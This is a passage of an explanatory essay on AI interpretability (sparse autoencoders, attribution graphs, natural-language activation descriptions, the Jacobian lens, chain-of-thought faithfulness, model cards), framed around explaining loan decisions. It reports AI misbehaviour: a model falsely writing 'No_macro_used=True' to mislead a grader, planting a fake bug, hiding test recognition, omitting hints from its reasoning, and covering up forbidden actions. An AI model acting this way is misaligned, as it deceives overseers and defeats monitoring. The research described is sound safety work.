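The three overlapping features from the earlier example, at 120 degrees to each other, show why the penalty is necessary. Suppose only the first is present, so the activations are (1, 0). Strengths of (1, 0, 0) rebuild them perfectly, but so do strengths of (2, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours the simpler description, (1, 0, 0).

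The penalty also makes the autoencoder get the activations slightly wrong, even with the right dictionary. If the first strength drops from 1 to 0.95, the reconstruction error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.095, and the total of 0.0975 is the lowest possible. Later designs have reduced the error, but Nanda and colleagues call what remains significant and see no sign of it going away.

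A finished dictionary has no words in it. Researchers describe a feature as they would a neuron, from the passages that activate it most strongly. A researcher can then test the description by steering, which means adding the feature's direction $d$ to the activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If a feature that seems to represent anger makes the text angrier, that supports the description in a way that reading passages couldn't. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tried this on GPT-2 XL in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reports that a single anger feature steered the model better than an existing anger direction, but that an attempt to do the same for weddings had more mixed results.

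The passages that activate a feature most strongly can make it seem more specific than it is. The popular guide describes how a feature that researchers interpreted as "God" might also respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also produced different dictionaries of features for the same model, which casts doubt on the idea that the features are the model's real components.

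Features also fail to activate when they should, partly because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for cities and another for Dallas. The word "Dallas" should activate both, but the penalty is lower if only the Dallas feature activates and its direction includes whatever the city feature would have added. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who used the city feature to find every mention of a city would miss Dallas without realizing it.

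### What happened when researchers put the features to work

Features with these flaws might still be good enough for practical jobs. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried them on a job that developers care about, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on prompts that included some jailbreaks, and tested them on other kinds of jailbreaks. One type of detector used a few features from a sparse autoencoder, and the other was an ordinary linear probe on all the raw activations.

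The DeepMind team expected detectors built from a few meaningful sparse autoencoder features to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because such detectors have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. However, the ordinary probes were nearly perfect and the feature-based detectors did worse. DeepMind then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

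One task is weak evidence against a whole method, but other experiments had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoder features in settings that should have suited them, such as spotting misleading correlations and badly labelled data, and simple methods did about as well. The researchers had hoped the autoencoders would do better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being misled several times by promising early results, which disappeared once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare against. They also doubt that a lower reconstruction error makes an autoencoder more useful, although much of the field had used it to measure progress.

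Probes have an advantage in all these comparisons because researchers have already specified what to look for. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Nanda and colleagues credit them with finding a goal that researchers had hidden in a model through training, and with showing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person. Anthropic still uses autoencoders and called them a valuable tool in its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. It is less clear whether they are the best tool even for this kind of open-ended search, because Cammarata argues that the network's own neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model with single neurons, which need no extra training, works about as well as steering it with trained methods.

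### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary of features doesn't show how a model uses those features to produce its output. To find that out, researchers look for circuits of connected features or neurons. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues studied a copy of a language model in which they kept the attention mechanism, which draws on earlier tokens, but replaced the neurons with a "cross-layer transcoder". A transcoder predicts the neurons' output from their input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. The cross-layer transcoder makes its predictions using a sparse set of features, each of which can contribute to its own layer and every later one.

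The transcoder's prediction is never exact. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term $e$ that makes up the difference between the neurons' real output $m$ and the predicted output $\hat{m}$:

$$m = \hat{m} + e$$

With this correction the copy gives the same answer as the original on that prompt. The researchers can then calculate how much each feature $s$ contributed to each later feature $t$, by multiplying its strength $a_s$ by the weight of the connection between them:

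$$\text{contribution}_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

A feature with a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The researchers remove the small contributions and draw the rest as an attribution graph, a diagram with the prompt at one end, the answer at the other, and arrows between the features.

In one prompt, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A user can't tell from that answer how the model reached it. The training data may well have contained the same question with its answer, so the model could have memorised them. It could also have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

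The graph supported the second account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes features representing the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which led to a separate set representing the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. The researchers then tested this by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is much better evidence of a two-step route than a probe could have given. A probe might have found "Texas" among the activations even if the model had memorised the answer, since texts about Dallas often mention Texas. But a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't explain why the swap produced the capital of California. The swap shows that the two-step route affects the answer, though it doesn't rule out a memorised shortcut that also pushes the model towards "Austin".

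The same approach sometimes contradicted the researchers' expectations. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and set out to show that it chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Instead they found that features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

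A circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps to explain why models invent facts. It is on by default and makes the model say that it lacks the information to answer. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, switch the circuit off. When the researchers activated these features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model quite consistently said that he plays chess. The model can make a similar error without interference when a name is familiar but it has no other information about the person. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" may explain why training leaves such faults in place.

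### How much of the computation the graphs capture

The Dallas example was one of the successes. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts, according to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, Knowledge Atlas' notes on the research. Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation. A person needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words. A mortgage file can run to thousands of words, and a model may write thousands more before it reaches a recommendation.

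One cause of the trouble is the error terms, which make the copy's answer match the original model's but are just lists of leftover numbers with no description. If most of the influence on an answer passes through them, the graph traces the answer back to numbers that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier words the attention mechanism drew on, so it can show what the model did with "Dallas" but not why attention drew on that word rather than another.

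A more serious concern is that the copy may work differently from the original model. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the neurons' output, but different procedures can produce the same output. Someone who has memorised the times tables and someone who adds up six sevens will both say 42. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the mechanisms in its graphs may come from its tools rather than the model. Experiments like the Texas swap guard against this because researchers perform them on the original model, but they check only the arrows researchers choose to test, out of the many a graph can contain.

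In *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, a May 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued that the whole project was a mistake. They said years of effort had produced little insight into how AI systems behave, which was unsurprising because large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and a description short enough for a person to follow will leave out most of what matters. They would rather work from the top down. Just as a meteorologist tracks fronts and pressure without following every molecule, an AI researcher can look for broad patterns of activation that go with honesty or deception, and adjust them.

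The Dallas experiment is a fair answer to the charge that the field has found nothing, though a sceptic could reply that tracing two steps of school geography falls far short of explaining a loan decision. The argument from complexity is harder to answer, because an accurate account with a hundred thousand parts would be too long for anyone to read. That would remain true even though the hours per prompt should fall now that AI agents can do much of the labour, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. Hendrycks and Hiscott also seem right about which tools would be useful first, since Lindsey's team corrected the tests of Sonnet 4.5 with one broad direction and no circuit.

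### Training a model to be readable

If ordinary models are too tangled to trace, developers could train models with fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-scale experiment of this kind at OpenAI. The researchers forced most of the weights to zero during training, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. The sparsity here is in the network's own connections, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a sparse description of an ordinary network after training.

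To compare sparse models with ordinary ones, the team gave each model a set of simple tasks and, for each task, removed as many parts as they could while the model could still do it. The parts that remained were the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, the rest of the network couldn't make up for the loss, and performance collapsed. This second test matters because a circuit could be enough for a task without being what the network normally uses.

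*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in such models have roles that can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. The paper's larger claim, that this holds for a large fraction of all the weights, is less impressive than it sounds because it includes the zero weights, which have no effect and so are easy to explain.

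A network with most of its connections missing is less efficient, because it has to be larger than an ordinary network to predict text equally well. AI chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers, so they save little time when zeros are scattered through the tables. Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that inherently readable models would become efficient enough for frontier systems. Rudin could recommend readable models for credit scoring because they lose little or no accuracy there, but a company that chose readable language models would fall behind its competitors.

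Gao and colleagues may have a way to avoid the cost of running a sparse model for customers. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's at each layer. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse model, which is easier to read, and use the bridges to test it in the ordinary one. But this method has the same problem as the transcoder, because the two models may reach the same output by different routes.

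### The change of aims at DeepMind and Anthropic

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying earlier that year that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way for interpretability to provide the robust guarantees that some people want from it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he and his colleagues published on 1 December 2025, explains what they planned to do instead.

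One reason was their disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They thought they had wasted much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of autoencoders without learning whether the features were useful. Another reason was that models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks. Most existing methods struggled with this behaviour because it tends to appear in large models that act as agents and write long chains of reasoning.

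The team now picks a practical problem and measures success on a "proxy task", a smaller version of the problem that gives a clear result. For example, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. The team tries the simplest method first, even if that is only a careful prompt, and moves to something more elaborate if that fails. They admit that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen test and miss every lie that matters.

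Their announcement drew criticism from opposite sides. A commenter who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another thought the team was abandoning the open-ended curiosity that produces breakthroughs, and argued that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what use their theories would be. Someone replied that most progress comes in small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that if it is judged against black-box methods that need far fewer, only the work that outperforms them will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

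That objection is strong when the concern is transparency. A probe that flags every harmful prompt would succeed by DeepMind's new standard and make a model safer to use, but the model would still be a black box. Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can also test understanding, for instance if researchers have to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. This seems a good standard, though a researcher could meet it for one behaviour and know nothing about the model's other behaviours.

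Anthropic kept the more ambitious goal for longer. In 2025 Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability would succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how those components interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models reason and generalise.

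Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Developers have so far relied heavily on reading what models write, including their reasoning, but that text may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

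DeepMind concedes more to the critique than Anthropic does. Nanda and his co-authors say outright that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, though they don't rule it out and don't want everyone to stop trying. Lindsey presents the shift as a response to immediate needs. But Anthropic would have had little reason to change its approach if it had been close to a full account of how its models work, because it needed such an account more than ever. Neither team concedes that models are unexplainable in principle. Both now expect useful results from partial explanations, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that they can get them.

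Partial explanations are less help to the refused mortgage applicant. In an undated information sheet, Anthropic tells businesses in regulated industries, such as financial services, that interpretability promises an "audit trail" for how a model produced a specific output. The Dallas graph is about the closest thing to an audit trail that anybody has published, and it covers a single question with a one-word answer. Lindsey's team plans to trace the causes of particular outputs in serious incidents, with specialists assigned to each, but a bank may refuse thousands of loans a week.

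## Explanations in words

A bank that wants to explain every refused loan needs text that a loan officer can read in a minute. Language models are good at producing such text. Researchers can train one to describe another model's activations in English, or they can read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Either text can be false. A loan officer who can't follow an attribution graph knows that she doesn't understand it, but a clear paragraph that gives the wrong reason could convince almost anyone. So the important question is whether these explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the output.

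### Turning activations into English and back

Nobody can mark a translation of activations directly, because nobody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this at Anthropic by having another model translate the text back. Their natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it squeezes the activations into a few short paragraphs of English instead of a few features. It uses three copies of the same model:

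1. The first copy stays unchanged. It reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one token.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives these numbers in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of them.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to work out the numbers.

If $h$ is the original list of activations and $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one, training tries to make the average of $|h - \hat{h}|^2$ as small as possible. The researchers express the result as the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt version captures:

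$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |h - \hat{h}|^2}{\text{average of } |h - \bar{h}|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing that average every time. If that error is 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the match is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by small steps that reduce its error. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to a close match. At first this didn't work, because a language model given raw activations in its prompt writes nonsense. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and summarise what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. They trained both copies on these summaries first. That alone gave a match of 0.3 to 0.4, and the later training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

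The descriptions have helped to solve a problem in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so they suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English and an answer left in the original language. They then found such examples. It is hard to think of a probe that would have led them to these examples.

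The method also helped find a goal that researchers had hidden in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI agent investigating the model found the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the descriptions, and in under 3% when it had only other tools. The agent had no access to the training data in either case.

### Why a close match can come with a false description

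A close match shows that the reconstructor can extract useful information from the description, but a person may understand the same description quite differently. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "umbrella" whenever a loan applicant had large debts, and the reconstructor learned to turn "umbrella" into the activations for large debts. The match would be excellent, but a person reading the text would not learn that the applicant had large debts. Something similar happened in early experiments without the summaries, where the text in some runs degenerated into garble while the match kept improving.

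Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind in the finished system by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes should have broken any code that relied on exact wording, but the match fell only slightly. The descriptions therefore seem to work mostly through their ordinary meaning.

The ordinary meaning of a description can still be wrong. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Training probably did little to discourage this mistake, because a reconstructor given the name of a Korean chronicle will produce activations suited to Korean history. The researchers deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it most, followed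 by false claims on the right subject, then irrelevant claims. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

A stranger invention appeared while Opus 4.6 was completing the "grab it" couplet that Anthropic had earlier given to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were nowhere in the text. False claims were common, and about as common late in training as early on, even though the match had improved a great deal. This seems to be the best evidence that a better match doesn't make a description more truthful.

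The researchers found that statements about the general theme of a text are more reliable than details, and that a claim repeated at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. But they worked out these rules of thumb from claims about the text itself, which anyone can check by reading it. A bank would want claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are much harder to check. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may fill gaps with plausible guesses. If the activations represent high debt, it might write that the applicant has missed payments, because the two often go together.

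Researchers can test some of these claims by editing them. In the couplet, descriptions at the end of the first line suggested that Opus 4.6, like the older model, was already planning to rhyme on "rabbit". The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". Some other results were odd, such as a line that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

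That edit put the word "mouse" into the description, which may have just made the word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 hidden instructions that included a formula rewarding even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no odd numbers and no instruction to choose one. This is good evidence that the description correctly explained why the model had disobeyed. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the result doesn't seem to appear in the version of the model that customers use.

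Even a perfectly reliable verbaliser would have to generate a lot of text. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so reading one activation per token of a 2,000-token mortgage application would produce a million tokens of explanation, which someone would then have to interpret.

### Tests that Claude recognised but did not mention

The most widely reported result concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which a model fixes bugs in real software, Anthropic found signs in the descriptions that Opus 4.6 recognised the test on 26% of problems. Such signs appeared in under 1% of real claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. They appeared 16% of the time on a test of whether the model would do damage while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model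 never wrote that it suspected a test.

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, produced a description for each, and had an AI grader look for references to a test. If even one description contained such a reference, the whole response counted. If the 50 descriptions were independent, a chance of only 0.6% for each would be enough to produce the 26%:

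$$1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 0.26$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and warn that 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The comparison with ordinary conversations is more informative, because they applied the same rule to both. The grader also seems fairly accurate, since it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they marked by hand.

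Nobody can directly check what the model "believed", so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. For 11 tests, they had Claude rewrite the questions to sound more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. The measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance. It also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

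The measure can miss recognition even when the model writes it down. One test gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed any suspicion. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens out of several thousand, so they would often miss the relevant sentence, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The 26% is therefore better evidence that unwritten recognition exists than of how common it is, though auditors have to allow for it either way.

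### Words the model may use later

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, produces a ranked list of words instead of sentences, so there is much less room for invented details such as a white jacket. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that, for every token in the vocabulary, the lens estimates how much a model's activations at a given layer raise the chance that the model will write that token, immediately or later in the text.

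The method is named after the Jacobian, a table that records how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. If $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the list at the last layer, the lens uses the average of this table over a thousand passages and over all the later tokens in each:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

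To read the activations at some point in a new text, the researchers multiply them by $J_\ell$, rescale the result, and multiply it by $W$, the table the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens:

$$\text{scores} = W \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The averaging separates what an activation generally means from its role in a single text. Suppose a pattern of activations makes "spider" more likely in passages about webs, insects and Halloween, but makes "eight" more likely only in a passage with a question about legs. Averaged over a thousand passages, the effect on "eight" almost vanishes and the effect on "spider" remains, so the lens would list "spider" for that pattern.

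A word on the list might play no part in producing the answer, just as a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers swapped one word for another in the model's activations. They measured how strongly the activations pointed in each word's direction, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged.

| What the model had to do | Swap | Output before | Output after |
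|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the sport it had picked | soccer → rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Give the capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ended in "night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of "small" in Chinese | big → long (in English) | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |

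The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the lens had revealed an unwritten step. In the couplet, the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which suggests that the planned ending affected the rest of the line.

The swaps fail fairly often. On 50 questions that needed an unwritten step, like the one about the spider, they produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, they worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures came where the original word was only weakly present. The direction for "ant" might also already contain a little of "6", so the researchers compared swaps of the middle step with direct swaps of the answer. The middle-step swaps had to happen earlier in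 the network to work, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first and then its number of legs.

The J-space is Anthropic's name for the part of the activations that these words can describe. It holds roughly 25 words at a time and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers removed its strongest contents throughout a text, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on questions that take several steps to answer fell to almost zero. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) relates the J-space to a theory of human consciousness in which the brain broadcasts a few thoughts to many specialised systems. The company leaves open whether Claude experiences anything, and the lens would be just as useful if the comparison were wrong.

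### What a list of words leaves out

The lens can only show concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary. For example, "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text the model reads) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to realise that the two belong together. The researchers have a way to extend the lens to phrases, but expect that others can improve it. Some abstract ideas may be spread across so many words that nobody would recognise them.

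A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. If the lens listed "debt", "income" and "refuse" for a mortgage application, a loan officer couldn't tell whether the income had counted for or against the applicant, or whether the debt was hers or her husband's. A natural language autoencoder could state these relations in a sentence, but it might make them up. Neither method currently gives an account both complete enough to use as a reason and reliable enough to put in a letter to the applicant.

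In about the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and even in the middle layers some make no sense to the researchers. Those that do make sense can be startling. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to plant a fake one and present it as a discovery, "panic" and "fake" appeared several times. Heaven (2026) points out in *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (MIT Technology Review) that this is still a very sophisticated form of word association.

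Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, tried the lens and told Heaven that it was "very good and interesting work". He found its contents mundane much of the time, but was occasionally surprised by what looked like internal themes. He also warned that the lens can miss things that are present in the model. He compared it to an x-ray, which shows much less than the scanner he would like to have, the handheld one from *Star Trek* that reveals everything. Auditing, he said, probably needs more of a guarantee. Goodfire sells competing tools, but the paper describes much the same limitation, and a method that covers under a tenth of the variation can't show that a model had no other reason for its answer.

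### What models write before they answer

A model learns to write a chain of thought mainly because doing so leads to better answers, and the text can help with that without listing everything that affected the answer. It would still be the obvious explanation for a bank to keep on file, because the model already produces it in full sentences and no special equipment is needed.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as normal and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If a model picks C without the hint and B with it, the hint very probably changed the answer, so a faithful account of the reasoning should mention the hint. The researchers looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches that would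 have happened by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, in about 39%. The other transcripts contained reasoning that led to B but no sign of the hint that had made the difference. A mortgage model could likewise turn down an applicant because of her postcode, and its reasoning might describe her income and debts accurately without mentioning the postcode.

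The experiment shows that a chain of thought can be badly incomplete, but it doesn't show that the written steps have no effect on the answer. A model can follow a hint to pick B without writing anything down, but a long calculation is harder to do without written steps. When Anthropic's researchers removed the strongest contents of the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at school mathematics problems if it had to answer at once, but its performance fell considerably less if it could write out its working. The written steps were evidently helping it reach the answers. A reader can therefore have more confidence in reasoning that the model needs to get the answer, although even necessary steps may not be the only influences on it.

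So it matters how much a model can do without writing. Opus 4.5 correctly answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing out any steps. The Jacobian lens shows 21 at the top of the list in a layer about 70% of the way through the network, then 42 a little later and 49 near the end. The model goes through two unwritten steps before the answer, and a model that can do more of these steps needs a chain of thought less.

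Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are now old, and their percentages may not apply to current models. But the newer findings, which worried Lindsey's team, are that Mythos 5.2 can do more without written steps and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Neither finding means that what these models write is more often false, because a model that skips steps may write an accurate account that is too short to explain much. The chain of thought was the easiest explanation to get, but it seems to be weaker evidence of how the newest models reach their answers than it was for their predecessors.

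Sometimes the written text is untrue. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros, which are small programs that generate other code. It used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, while its written output did not. The descriptions could be wrong about the motive, but comparing the line with the code shows that the line was false.

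### Asking a model about its own activations

A user can also ask a model why it gave an answer. The model generates this explanation as it does any other text, and it was trained on many examples of people giving reasons, so the explanation will probably sound sensible whether or not it is right. Jack Lindsey tested in 2025 whether such reports can have any basis in the model's internal state by setting part of that state himself, so that he knew what it was.

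Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes how Lindsey added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations, much as researchers do when steering a model, and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and less capable models did much worse. When Lindsey injected "betrayal", Opus 4.1 reported "something that feels like an intrusive thought" and named the concept. Lindsey said the ability had emerged without training.

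Twenty percent is a poor rate for a system that people might rely on, but it is far above chance, since a model that picked a concept at random would almost never name the right one. The reports also contained claims that nobody could verify. For example, Opus 4.1 said that the thought felt sudden and unconnected to the conversation. The injection was unconnected to it, but a model could produce the same sentence from what people have written about intrusive thoughts.

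Anthropic's researchers later repeated a version of the experiment with the Jacobian lens. They injected each of 100 concepts while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was processing the question, and it named the right concept in most trials. But this test was easier, because the researchers had started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. Lindsey was most interested in how a model detects that there is a thought at all. When nothing was injected, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The lens showed "elephant" among the activations while the model was still processing the question, so even this mistaken report had a source inside the model.

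The team also found part of the mechanism, which involves attention heads, small units that carry information from one token to another. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that were best at passing on J-space contents, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. So these reports depend on the model's internal state, at least in an artificial setting where researchers have planted a single word in that state.

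But they depend on only a small part of that state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The swap had changed the model's report about the language but not the information that controlled its writing.

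The experiment shows that a model's answer to a question about a text can come from different activations than its processing of the text, though no one edits a bank's model this way during a loan decision. If a loan officer asks the model why it rejected an applicant and it cites her debts, the answer may be true. The officer could check it better by lowering the debts on the form and rerunning the application than by asking another question.

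## Documentation that developers publish about their models

Developers can publish facts about a model that its users can't discover by testing it. A loan officer can lower the debts on an application and rerun it, but she can't learn that way whose loans the model was trained on, who tested it, or whether its developer advises against using it for mortgages. The developer knows these things and only has to write them down. But even a perfectly documented language model would still be a black box, because its developer can't publish reasons for its outputs that nobody has found.

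### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset used in machine learning come with a datasheet, just as even the simplest electronic component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet explains a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions it should answer, including who created the dataset, on whose behalf and who paid for it; whether it contains every possible case or only a sample; and, if it concerns people, whether it identifies groups by gender or race and whether the data came from the people themselves or from a third party.

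A datasheet's answer to the question about samples can matter a lot. A bank that trains a model on its past loans knows only whether the people it lent to repaid. If its loan officers used to turn down most self-employed applicants, the data will include few of them, and the model's predictions about them may be poor. The next user would learn about this gap from a datasheet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations keep any training dataset without a datasheet out of their registries.

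Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of a model card. The developer identifies the model and its purpose, names the groups and conditions that might affect its performance, and describes the measures, test data and training data. The developer also reports the results, discusses ethical questions, and adds warnings and advice. Mitchell's team intended each card to be a page or two long. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the two cards they wrote as examples, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

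"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommended that developers break down a model's results by group and by combinations of groups, which was probably its most useful advice. Suppose a bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers who all repaid, and the model wrongly predicts default for 60 of them. A breakdown would show whether those errors fell disproportionately on one group, such as older women.

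| Wrong predictions of default | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 250 (2%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 6% |
| Men | 25 of 250 (10%) | 5 of 250 (2%) | 6% |
| Everyone | 6% | 6% | 6% |

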